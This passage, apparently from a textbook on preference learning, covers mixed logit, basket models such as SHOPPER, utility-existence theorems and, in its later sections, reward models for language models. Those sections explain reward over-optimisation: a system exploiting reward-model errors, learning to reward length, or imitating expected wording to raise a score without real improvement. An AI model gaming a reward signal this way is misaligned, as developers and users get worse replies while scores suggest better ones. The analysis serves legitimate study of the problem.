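where Lᵢ(β) is the logit probability for someone with weights β, and f describes how common those weights are. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove that under mild conditions some mixed logit comes as close as we like to any random utility model. So the learner need not know the true pattern of substitution in advance. The theorem has two limits, which McFadden and Train state themselves. It doesn't show which distribution to use or how complicated it must be, and it doesn't guarantee that the available choices will determine that distribution.

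The integral has no simple formula, so learners approximate it by simulation. They draw many sets of weights at random, calculate the logit probability for each set and average the results. With 1,000 draws per purchase, a record of six million purchases would take six billion logit calculations every time the learner adjusts its estimates. Estimating the distribution also takes more data than estimating a single set of weights. With 20 features and normally distributed weights, the learner has to estimate 20 averages and 210 variances and covariances.

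The extra flexibility can be worth this. *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999) compared mixed logit with ordinary logit on Californian households' choices of cars. Mixed logit fitted significantly better, although a better fit doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

Mixed logit helps less when the learner studies one person. If Ines's weights never change, the model has nothing to average over, and adding a duplicate lunch will make the forecast wrong as before. The learner can assume that her weights vary from day to day, so she wants something hot on some days and something light on others. McFadden notes that a person who draws a new utility function each day is formally the same as a population with many fixed utility functions. But the learner then has to use Ines's choices alone to estimate how her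 weights vary, unless it assumes that they vary from day to day as other people's do.

### Learning the features from baskets

Somebody still has to decide which features to record. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Studying Product Competition Using Representation Learning*, point out that the features that matter for coffee are unlikely to matter for household cleaners, and that some, such as the appeal of the packaging, are hard to measure. For a large catalogue, the learner can instead infer the features from what people buy together.

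*SHOPPER* (Ruiz, Athey and Blei, 2017) presents a model that does this. The model adapts a method from language processing, in which programs represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it. SHOPPER treats products as words and baskets as sentences. Each product gets a list of 100 numbers, its latent attributes, which nobody assigns or names. Ruiz and colleagues fitted the model to 570,878 baskets bought by 3,206 customers at a large grocery store over 97 weeks. The baskets held about six million purchases of 5,590 products.

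In the model, a customer fills her basket one product at a time. At each step she takes the product with the highest utility, or goes to the checkout, which counts as a product of its own. The utility of product c as the next item is the sum of these parts, plus extreme-value noise:

- The product's general popularity.
- How well its attributes match this customer's tastes, θ·α_c, where α_c is the product's list of attributes and θ is the customer's list of weights on them.
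- A penalty for price, which depends on the customer and the product, multiplied by the logarithm of today's price relative to the product's average price.
- An adjustment for the week of the year, which lets the model learn that turkeys sell before Thanksgiving.
- How well the product goes with what is already in the basket, ρ_c·ᾱ, where ᾱ is the average of the attributes in the basket and ρ_c describes which attributes product c goes well with.

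The last part lets taco shells in the basket raise the utility of taco seasoning. Fully describing preferences over baskets of 374 kinds of product would require a separate utility for each of 2³⁷⁴ baskets, a number with 113 digits. SHOPPER describes the preferences of all 3,206 customers with about 430,000 numbers.

Store records don't show the order in which a customer picked up her shopping, so the model has to account for every possible order. Ten products can be picked up in 3.6 million different orders, and the fitting procedure samples one or a few of them at a time.

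A customer who decides one step at a time might put taco seasoning in her basket, then reach the shells and decide they are too expensive. Ruiz and colleagues therefore added a step they call thinking ahead. The model adds the utility of the best item that could come next to the utility of each product, so the high price of the shells also makes the seasoning less appealing. They tested this on simulated customers who buy either hot dogs with buns or taco shells with seasoning, and never just one item from a pair. The table shows the predicted first choice of a simulated parent when taco shells are expensive.

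| Product | Without thinking ahead | With thinking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hot dogs | 18% | 24% |
| Hot dog buns | 17% | 24% |
| Taco shells | 14% | 6% |
| Taco seasoning | 17% | 6% |

### How accurate is SHOPPER?

To test the model on real data, Ruiz and colleagues held back the last two months of baskets. They grouped the products into 374 categories, such as oranges and flour, so the model had to predict that someone bought oranges, but not which kind. For each held-back item, the model used the rest of the basket to assign a probability to every category. They reported average log probabilities, which the table converts into the typical probability a model gave to the category the customer bought. Guessing at random among the categories would give 0.27%.

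| Model | All held-back items | Items priced over 15% above or below their monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Item vectors only (Bernoulli embeddings) | 0.60% | 0.52% |
| Customer tastes only (Poisson factorisation) | 0.73% | 0.63% |
| SHOPPER without prices or seasons | 0.87% | 0.81% |
| Full SHOPPER | 0.89% | 0.97% |

These probabilities are small because there are hundreds of categories and shopping lists vary. The differences between the models are more informative. The full model gave the right item about 1.2 times the probability that the best rival model did, and about 1.5 times when the price was unusual. Including thinking ahead in the model also helped a little on the real data, raising the typical probability by about 5% when the task was to predict a whole basket.

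The result for unusual prices is the most valuable, because a record of purchases is of little use to a shop if it can't help predict the effect of changing a price. But neither of the other models in the table uses prices, so SHOPPER had an obvious advantage there. Ruiz and colleagues also tried a simpler logit model that included prices, and it predicted the last two months worse than all the others. The store also chose the unusual prices itself, in weeks when it may have expected unusual demand. An experiment that set prices at random would be a stricter test.

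SHOPPER can separate products that go together from products that the same people happen to like. Parents buy nappies and baby formula on the same trip, but a shortage of formula wouldn't make them want fewer nappies. Price changes help to tell the two cases apart, because a higher price for one of two complements reduces sales of the other, and most products in the store changed price often. Fitted to all 5,590 products, the model paired soft taco tortillas with taco seasoning and hot dog buns with frankfurters, without any information about what the products were for.

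Chen and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Product2Vec. It first learns a vector for each product from the other products in the same baskets. It then uses these vectors in a logit model of choices within one category, where they replace a separate constant for each product. A prediction counts as a hit if the product with the highest utility is the one the customer bought. Product2Vec had a hit rate of 14.8%, compared with 14.2% for traditional choice models, and took 94% less time. In a separate comparison, its hit rate was 14.1% and SHOPPER's was 12.8%. Product2Vec's main advantage over traditional models is speed, and even the best of these models predicts the wrong product about six times out of seven.

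### Features for products that nobody has bought

Learning attributes from baskets loses part of the appeal of Lancaster's idea, because a new product hasn't been in any basket and so has no vector in SHOPPER or Product2Vec. The learner needs features that are available before the first sale, and most new products have at least a description and a picture.

Some earlier models had used product descriptions and pictures to estimate how much people like each product on average. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) uses them to estimate which products' utilities rise and fall together from person to person, information that ordinary logit lacks. If two novels have similar covers and blurbs, a reader who likes one more than average probably likes the other more than average too, so each would lose sales to the other.

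Holding back some purchases is not enough to test such a model, because a purchase shows which novel a reader bought but not which one she would have bought if the shop had run out of it. The researchers therefore designed an experiment to measure substitution directly, and used it to compare several ways of turning text and images into numbers. The paper also describes surveys in which people judge whether product A is closer to B or to C, and their answers are used to build a map of products. This method can pick up similarities that don't appear in a description, but each new product requires a new survey.

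Good estimates of substitution would show which novels a new one competes with but not whether readers want it, and a publisher needs to know both.

Reward models are another example of features learned from text. Koyejo notes that AI researchers use "reward" for what choice theorists call utility. A reward model scores a reply from its text, so it can score replies that nobody has compared with anything. There are far more possible replies than products in a supermarket, and almost every reply the model scores is new. Koyejo adds that most such applications pool everyone's comparisons into one model, although differences between individuals may matter.

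### Features that nobody recorded

Suppose the canteen has two curries with the same spiciness, portion size and price, but one of them is burnt. The learner has to give them the same utility, and more data won't change that unless somebody records how the food tastes. The usual remedy is to add a constant for each product to account for whatever the features miss. After a few weeks, the burnt curry would have a low constant. But a new product has no purchases to estimate its constant from, so the remedy works only for products with enough purchases to estimate their utility without features.

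Hidden quality does more damage when prices follow it. Suppose better tinned tomatoes cost more, at €1 for each extra point of quality, and the utility of a tin is

0.6 × quality − 0.5 × price.

If the data doesn't include quality, price is the only sign of it. A tin that costs €1 more has one more point of quality, so its utility is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 higher. The learner therefore estimates that paying €1 more raises a shopper's utility by 0.1. Its predictions are correct as long as prices keep tracking quality, so they would match held-back purchases from the same shelf. If the shop then charges €2 more for the same tin, the learner predicts that its utility will rise by 0.2, when it actually falls by 1.

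SHOPPER avoids the simplest form of this problem by comparing each price with that product's average, so lasting differences in quality end up in the popularity term. Changes in demand over time are harder to handle. Demand for sweets rises before Halloween, when a shop may also discount them, so Ruiz and colleagues let demand vary by calendar week. These weekly effects don't account for a local festival that falls in a different week each year.

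Chen and colleagues criticise SHOPPER on this point and use what economists call a control function. They first predict each product's price from its price that week in the chain's other stores. The difference between the actual and predicted price may reflect hidden local demand, so they add it to the choice model as a separate variable, which keeps its effect out of the weight on price. The method assumes that hidden demand is local. If a television advertisement raises demand everywhere, prices in the other stores will reflect this too, and the bias returns.

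Prices can also affect learned features. In an example from Chen and colleagues, people buying bottled water are more likely to switch between Aquafina and Dasani, which cost about the same, than to switch to the much more expensive VOSS. A vector learned from baskets may therefore partly encode price, and the choice model would then count price twice. Chen and colleagues deal with this by including price explicitly when they train the vectors. A reward model has the same problem, and nobody can inspect its features. If the better replies in its training data also tend to be longer, it may learn to reward length, and it will keep predicting well until someone trains an AI system to write long replies.

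### Interactions and unfamiliar products

A weighted sum of features treats a basket as the sum of its contents, so it can't represent the fact that pasta needs sauce. SHOPPER adds interactions between pairs of products. A catalogue of 10,000 products has about 50 million pairs, but the model can compute a value for every pair from two lists of 100 numbers per product, or two million numbers in all. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that it can't represent three products that complement each other only as a group. Suppose Ines makes a soup from coconut milk, lemongrass and curry paste, and has no use for any two of them without the third. The model would have to score either every pair as useful or the whole set as useless. The model also has no budget constraint, so a full trolley doesn't make the next item harder to afford.

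Predictions from features are least reliable for options outside the range of the data. In the canteen example, each point of spiciness doubled the odds. If the kitchen adds a 400-gram vindaloo with a spiciness of 6, the learner predicts that Ines will take it over the curry 94% of the time. She has never had a lunch spicier than 2, and her choices so far would look the same whether she loves very hot food or can't eat it.

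Electric cars were a real product of this kind. Purchases of petrol cars contain no information about how much people mind charging a battery overnight. Brownstone and Train instead used a survey that offered Californian households hypothetical cars running on petrol, natural gas, methanol or electricity. But people answering such a survey may have little idea what living with an electric car is like. Jensen (2015) used answers from people who took the same survey before and after trying one, and found that typical choice models forecast too little long-run demand. Forecasts that allowed for how a new technology spreads through a population showed slow sales at first and faster growth later. The weights a learner estimates before a product arrives may be accurate at the time but wrong a few years later, once people know the product.

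### A utility over something else

With features, a learner can rank thousands of products after a manageable number of choices, place a new product before anyone buys it, and forecast the effect of a price change better than models that ignore prices. None of this was possible with a table of labels. However, the learner now estimates a utility over descriptions rather than over the objects of choice alone, and a person or another program has to supply a description for every object.

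For a fixed person, menu and day, the descriptions still produce a ranking of the objects. But the ranking can change even when the objects stay the same. For example, a model that uses text may give a product a different utility after a shop rewrites its description. Osborne and Rubinstein's participants did something similar when they ranked a single weekend in Paris as if it were two different options.

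McFadden and Train describe a result, nicknamed "mother logit", which shows that the logit formula can reproduce almost any pattern of choice if each option's score may depend on the features of every other option on the menu. This extended model could fit the attraction effect, but its scores are no longer utilities, because an option has no value apart from the menu it is on.

SHOPPER's scores depend on the basket in a similar way. Suppose that crisps in the basket raise the utility of salsa by 1, while salsa in the basket raises the utility of crisps by only 0.2. The model permits this because Ruiz and colleagues chose not to require the two effects to be equal. Let crisps alone be worth c and salsa alone be worth s. The two together are worth c + s + 1 if Ines picks up the crisps first, but c + s + 0.2 if she picks up the salsa first. The same basket has two different utilities, so no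 single utility function over baskets matches what the model has learned.

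## What happens when the set of options has no limit?

A canteen or a shop offers a finite number of options, so we can turn any ranking of them into a utility function by counting how many options rank below each one. But Ines can buy any amount of rice, down to a fraction of a gram, and an AI system can write a reply of any length. When there are infinitely many options, a ranking may have no utility function. Even if it has one, a learner may not get close to it, however many choices it sees.

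### A ranking with no utility function

Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* shows that a utility function exists even for an endless list of options, as long as we can number them first, second, third and so on. We assign the first option any utility, then assign each later option a utility above, below, between or equal to the earlier ones, depending on where it ranks. This always works because there is another number between any two different numbers. We can list all finite texts in order, shortest first, so every ranking of written replies has a utility function.

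Quantities that vary continuously don't fit into such a list. Suppose Ines cares about lentils above all else. Of any two bundles she takes the one with more lentils, however small the difference, and she looks at the rice only if the lentils are exactly equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in the same way, letter by letter. Her preferences are complete and transitive, yet no utility function represents them. Osborne and Rubinstein, who credit the result to the economist Gérard Debreu, give a short proof by contradiction:

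1. Suppose a utility function u exists. For each amount of lentils between 0 and 1 kilo, compare a bundle with no rice and a bundle with a kilo of rice. Ines prefers the second, so u gives it a higher number, and there is an interval between the two numbers.
2. Take a larger and a smaller amount of lentils. Ines prefers the larger amount without rice to the smaller amount with rice, so the whole interval for the larger amount lies above the interval for the smaller one. No two intervals overlap.
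3. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers. Since the intervals don't overlap, each amount of lentils gets a different fraction.
4. We can list all the fractions one after another, but Georg Cantor proved that we can't list all the amounts between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions, so u can't exist.

The problem disappears if Ines's scale shows only whole grams. With at most 1,000 grams of each food, the function 1,001 × lentils + rice represents her ranking, because one more gram of lentils adds 1,001 and rice can add at most 1,000. If the scale shows tenths of a gram, the multiplier on lentils has to exceed 10,000, and it grows without limit as the scale gets finer.

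A learner that has seen only whole grams could therefore fit her choices perfectly and still mispredict choices that involve fractions of a gram. With a weight of 1,001 on lentils, it predicts that she will take 500 grams of lentils and 200 grams of rice over 500.1 grams of lentils alone, but she takes the 500.1 grams.

Debreu found a condition, continuity, that rules out such cases. A preference is continuous if small enough changes to two options never reverse a strict preference between them. Ines's preference is not continuous, because she prefers 500 grams of lentils with a kilo of rice to 500 grams of lentils alone, but adding any amount of lentils to the second bundle, however small, reverses her choice. Debreu's theorem covers any space of options in which some countable list contains options as close as we like to every option in the space. On such a space, every complete, transitive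 and continuous preference has a continuous utility function.

Dean proves a simpler version that covers ordinary bundles. We list the bundles whose quantities are all fractions and number them as before, keeping the numbers between −1 and 1. Any other bundle gets the lowest number that is at least as high as the number of every listed bundle Ines ranks equal to or below it. If Ines prefers one bundle to another, at least two listed bundles lie strictly between them in her ranking because her preferences are continuous, so the better bundle gets the higher number.

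In practice, the lack of a utility function rarely hinders learning. A utility function can represent lexicographic preferences over any finite set of options, and no finite record of purchases can show that a consistent shopper's preferences aren't continuous. Ines, whose preferences are lexicographic, would spend all her money on lentils in a shop, and a function that counts lentils would fit every receipt. It is harder to infer her ranking of all the options from the few she has faced.

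### When more choices settle the ranking

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) considers a learner that offers a person one pair of options after another. After each choice, the learner picks some ranking that fits all the choices so far. The paper examines when these rankings must approach the person's own.

An earlier version of the paper, *Preference Identification* (2017), shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Ines always prefers more soup, up to a litre, and the learner asks about more and more pairs of amounts without ever offering an empty bowl. If the smallest amount so far is 10 millilitres, a ranking could put the empty bowl at the top, fall steeply until 10 millilitres, and rise from there. This ranking is continuous and fits every answer so far, but it places no soup above a full litre. If the learner offers one millilitre next, a similar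 ranking with its lowest point at one millilitre can still fit. No finite number of answers rules out every such ranking, although the full infinite set would.

Offering an empty bowl wouldn't solve the general problem. Chambers and colleagues show that, whatever the person's preference and whatever the questions, a learner can pick rankings that fit every answer and yet drift towards total indifference between all options. They then prove that this can't happen under the following conditions:

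- The options on offer eventually come as close as we like to every possible option, and the learner eventually asks about every pair of them.
- The person's preference is continuous.
- The preference is locally strict. Whenever one option is at least as good as another, arbitrarily small changes to the two can make the first strictly better. This rules out whole regions of options between which the person is indifferent.
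- The learner considers only a closed class of locally strict preferences. If preferences in the class get closer and closer to some limit, the limit must also be in the class.

The soup example fails the last condition. As the dip moves towards zero, the rankings approach one in which an empty bowl ties with every amount of soup, and that limit isn't locally strict.

Under these conditions (and a technical one that ordinary bundles meet), every way of fitting the answers leads to the same preference in the end. If Ines strictly prefers one bundle to another, the learner will rank the two as she does from some point on, even if it never offers her that exact pair.

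For food and other goods, we can replace the abstract conditions with a familiar assumption. Chambers and colleagues show that it is enough for preferences to be continuous, satisfy a weak form of transitivity, and always favour more of every good. This rules out the dip in the soup ranking. We can also infer the ranking of many other pairs from each answer. If Ines takes 2 kilos of rice and 4 of lentils over 4 kilos of rice and 2 of lentils, she must also prefer any bundle with more of both foods than the first bundle to any bundle with less of both than the second.

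The result still holds when Ines sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the learner draws its pairs at random from the whole space, exact ties almost never come up, and Ines picks the option she prefers more than half the time. As she answers more questions, the probability that the preference contradicting the fewest answers is close to her own rises towards one. The learner doesn't need to know how often she makes mistakes or which choices she finds difficult.

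### A limit without a deadline

More choices eventually settle the ranking, but it may be impossible to tell in advance how many the learner needs. Suppose every menu offers Ines two bags, each holding one kilo of rice and lentils combined. A bag with more lentils has less rice, so the assumption that more is better doesn't rank any of the bags. As the share of lentils rises, the bags could switch between getting better and getting worse for her any number of times.

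If her ranking goes up and down every 10 grams, answers about bags 50 grams apart could miss the pattern completely, but answers about bags one gram apart would reveal it. For any one person, some spacing is fine enough to get nearly all clear preferences right, but no single spacing works for every person she might be. In the limit theorem, the number of answers needed can depend on the person, but a bound on that number has to hold for everyone.

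Chambers and colleagues therefore give a bound only for classes with finite VC dimension. These include expected utility over a fixed list of prizes, but not the class of all rankings that favour more of everything. Even for expected utility with just three prizes and a person whose error rate stays clearly below half, their formula implies that halving the permitted error multiplies the number of answers by up to 65,536. This is an upper bound, and a learner may need far fewer.

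Learning the utilities themselves is harder than learning the ranking. A learner could double all its utilities after every answer without changing any predicted choice, so its numbers would never settle. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that fixing the scale doesn't always prevent this. Its positive results are for bets that pay money, and they assume that everyone prefers a bet that pays more in every case. Under that assumption, a learner that recovers the ranking can also recover the person's beliefs and utility for money in the standard models.

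Written replies have no such universal order. A longer reply isn't always better, and replies have no other quantity that everyone wants more of. A learner also can't assume that replies with similar wording have similar value, since deleting the word "not" from medical advice could make a safe reply dangerous.

### From a million comparisons to 10⁵⁰⁰ replies

Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of exactly 100 tokens. A million human comparisons cover at most two million of them. Even if the reward model learned those two million perfectly, its scores for the rest would come almost entirely from generalisation.

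A reward model generalises because it calculates every score with the same network. The network reads a prompt and a reply, turns them into a long list of numbers, and combines these into a score r. For each human comparison, training reduces

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))),

which is the Bradley–Terry model's penalty for a gap that is too small or has the wrong sign. Adjusting the network to widen one gap also changes the scores of replies that nobody has compared. If people keep choosing replies that answer the question directly, the network can learn to recognise directness and reward it in a new reply.

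The network may also learn to reward something that merely accompanied the better replies in its training data, such as their length.

### Why a search finds the errors

Developers use a reward model to find replies that people will like, as well as to predict choices. Finding replies depends far more on the model's highest scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the simplest method, best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N replies to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger N makes a good reply more likely, but also makes it more likely that one of the replies gets a high score because of an error in the reward model.

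Suppose the quality of ordinary replies follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. One reply in 10,000 is of a strange kind that people never saw during training. Its true quality is −3, but the reward model scores it above every ordinary reply.

| Replies written (N) | Chance that at least one is strange | Average quality of the reply returned |
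|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −0.5 |

If we tested this reward model on held-back choices between random pairs of replies, it would predict more than 99.9% of them correctly, because strange replies rarely come up. But a search for the highest-scoring of 10,000 replies would usually return one that the model had scored too high. Training a language model to get high scores has the same effect, because it makes high-scoring replies more common, whether or not those scores are accurate.

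### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers call this decline over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the standard measurements in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every reply would have been too expensive. They trained other reward models on the gold model's choices and then optimised against those. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the trained model's score kept rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happened with both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

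Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the divergence K, a measure of how much the optimised system's replies differ from the original system's. For best-of-N sampling, the usual formula is K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 3.6 for 100 replies and 8.0 for 8,192. The gold score initially grew with the square root of K. They also varied the number of comparisons but found no simple rule for its effect.

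Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply such a rule. In their mathematical model, the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons can improve the average quality by at most

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt.

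The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the system can at best return the best of those. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every reply were relevant, a thousand comparisons would allow an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million would allow at most 5.4. This limit is derived by assuming that comparing some replies gives no information about the others, so a reward model that generalises well could in principle exceed it.

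To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected between 600 and 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then ran best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 replies per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score each reward model reached.

For the smallest model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The exact formula is less certain, because a curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger models with noise-free labels, the square-root curve had a statistically significant advantage. Both logarithmic curves imply steeply diminishing returns. If the square-root curve continued, increasing the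 number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million would add only about 30% as much as increasing it from 600 to 300,000 did.

These peaks are also somewhat optimistic. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best value of N, but a developer would need new human judgments to know when to stop increasing it. The gold model is also itself a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people would notice the replies getting worse.

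An imperfect reward model does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that scores every reply too high by the same amount. Its ranking is still perfect, so a longer search does no harm. The paper also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which quality keeps improving, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the replies that a search tends to find.

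The paper's example from 2026 is a search over prompts. One change raised a system's score from 23.1% to 80.0% on how well its explanations matched the expected ones. The score rose because the system imitated the wording of the expected explanations, but it became no more precise at identifying defects.

### Staying near the training data

A defender of reward models can argue that they don't need to score all 10⁵⁰⁰ replies accurately, because most are gibberish that no language model would write. A reward model only has to rank the replies that a system is likely to produce, and its training data can come from that same system.

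The experiments support this argument for moderate searches, since optimising against the reward models improved the gold score even on 128 new test prompts. Large gains are also possible while staying close to the original system. With a divergence of 8, the formula allows an improvement of up to four standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-N sampling, ten times as many comparisons would then justify searching through roughly ten times as many replies.

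But a system can stay within a limit on divergence and still give untested replies. In the example with the strange replies, a divergence of 3.9 is enough for a system to give a strange reply half the time. Best-of-N sampling with 1,000 replies has a higher divergence, 5.9. The limit restricts how much the system changes overall, but all of that change can go toward exploiting the reward model's worst error.

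Developers can collect new comparisons of the replies that the search found and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Aouad and colleagues note that combining several reward models can also reduce over-optimisation. They expect the problem to get worse as AI agents work for longer on their own and become harder to keep near situations that people have already judged.

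So the reply is convincing for a chatbot that picks the best of a few dozen answers to ordinary questions. It is much weaker for a system that searches hard for high scores or works on tasks unlike those in its training data.

### Trade-offs that comparisons can't settle

Staying near the training data doesn't help when the comparisons leave out something the developer needs to know. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, an improvement worth 0.2 on each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, even though Model A is far better overall.

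Their impossibility proof needs only two prompts:

1. Suppose Model A gives the better reply to the first prompt and Model B gives the better reply to the second. The developer has to choose between these two models.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which reply is better on each prompt. One cares more about the first prompt and so prefers Model A overall. The other cares more about the second and prefers Model B.
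3. Both developers give the same answer to every comparison between replies to the same prompt, so their datasets are identical.
4. An algorithm that sees only these comparisons must recommend the same model to both. It is wrong for one of them.

More data can't help, because the datasets would still be identical if they covered every pair of replies to every prompt. However, the proof depends on comparing only replies to the same prompt. If the developers could compare the two models as wholes, their answers would differ. Whitfill and Slocum object that such comparisons are very slow, since a person might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots is better. It would be quicker to ask people which of two improvements on different prompts matters more. That question is still ordinal, but these two developers would answer it differently.

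The usual method uses a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how strong preferences are from how consistently people choose. Whitfill and Slocum point out that such a model would treat correcting an obvious spelling mistake as no less important than correcting dangerous medical advice, since people would almost always choose the better reply in both cases. Most datasets also contain each pair only once, so they don't show how consistent people are.

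Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one reply with another. The labellers gave more than 25,000 amounts and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Whitfill and Slocum then compared direct preference optimisation, which uses only the order of the replies, with a version that trains the language model to match the amounts.

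| Test | Order only | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the model that a labeller preferred, when two models differed on three prompts | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favoured the better reply in held-back pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each pair weighted by the amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot replies | 3.8% | 5.9% |

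The first row is the most direct test of their argument. The two methods disagreed in only 48 of 401 cases, but in those cases the amounts led to the right model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for the order alone. The other rows fit the idea that amounts shift effort from style to substance. They are weaker evidence that the method produces good models, because both versions favoured the better reply only slightly more than half the time and lost almost every contest with GPT-4. The amounts were also hypothetical, as nobody had to pay.

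### An assistant that misreads the menu

When Ines asks an AI assistant to choose for her, she usually describes the options in words instead of listing them. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) studies what she can then learn about the assistant's ranking. In the paper's example, someone asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the assistant interprets "economics" too broadly and recommends an article from a political science journal. The assistant may share that person's taste in papers but have chosen from a different set of options.

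Kops and Tsakas allow the assistant to misread menus, and assume only that if one menu is part of another, its reading of the first is part of its reading of the second. Suppose it recommends salad when Ines asks for a vegetarian lunch and soup when she asks for any lunch. It must have considered salad the second time too, so it ranks soup above salad. But we can't tell where it ranks curry, because it may not have considered curry. Kops and Tsakas prove that such changes in recommendation, and the chains they form, are the only evidence about the ranking. An assistant could therefore recommend exactly what Ines wants from every menu and still rank the options differently than she does.

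A stronger assumption makes the whole ranking identifiable. The assumption is that whenever the assistant's version of one menu is part of its version of another, the first menu really is part of the second. Ines can then offer the assistant one lunch at a time, see what it takes each lunch to be, and correct for the misreadings to work out its ranking from its other recommendations. But knowing the ranking doesn't make the recommendations usable. An assistant that mistakes curry for pasta, pasta for soup and soup for curry satisfies the assumption, yet it will recommend pasta when curry is the only lunch left.
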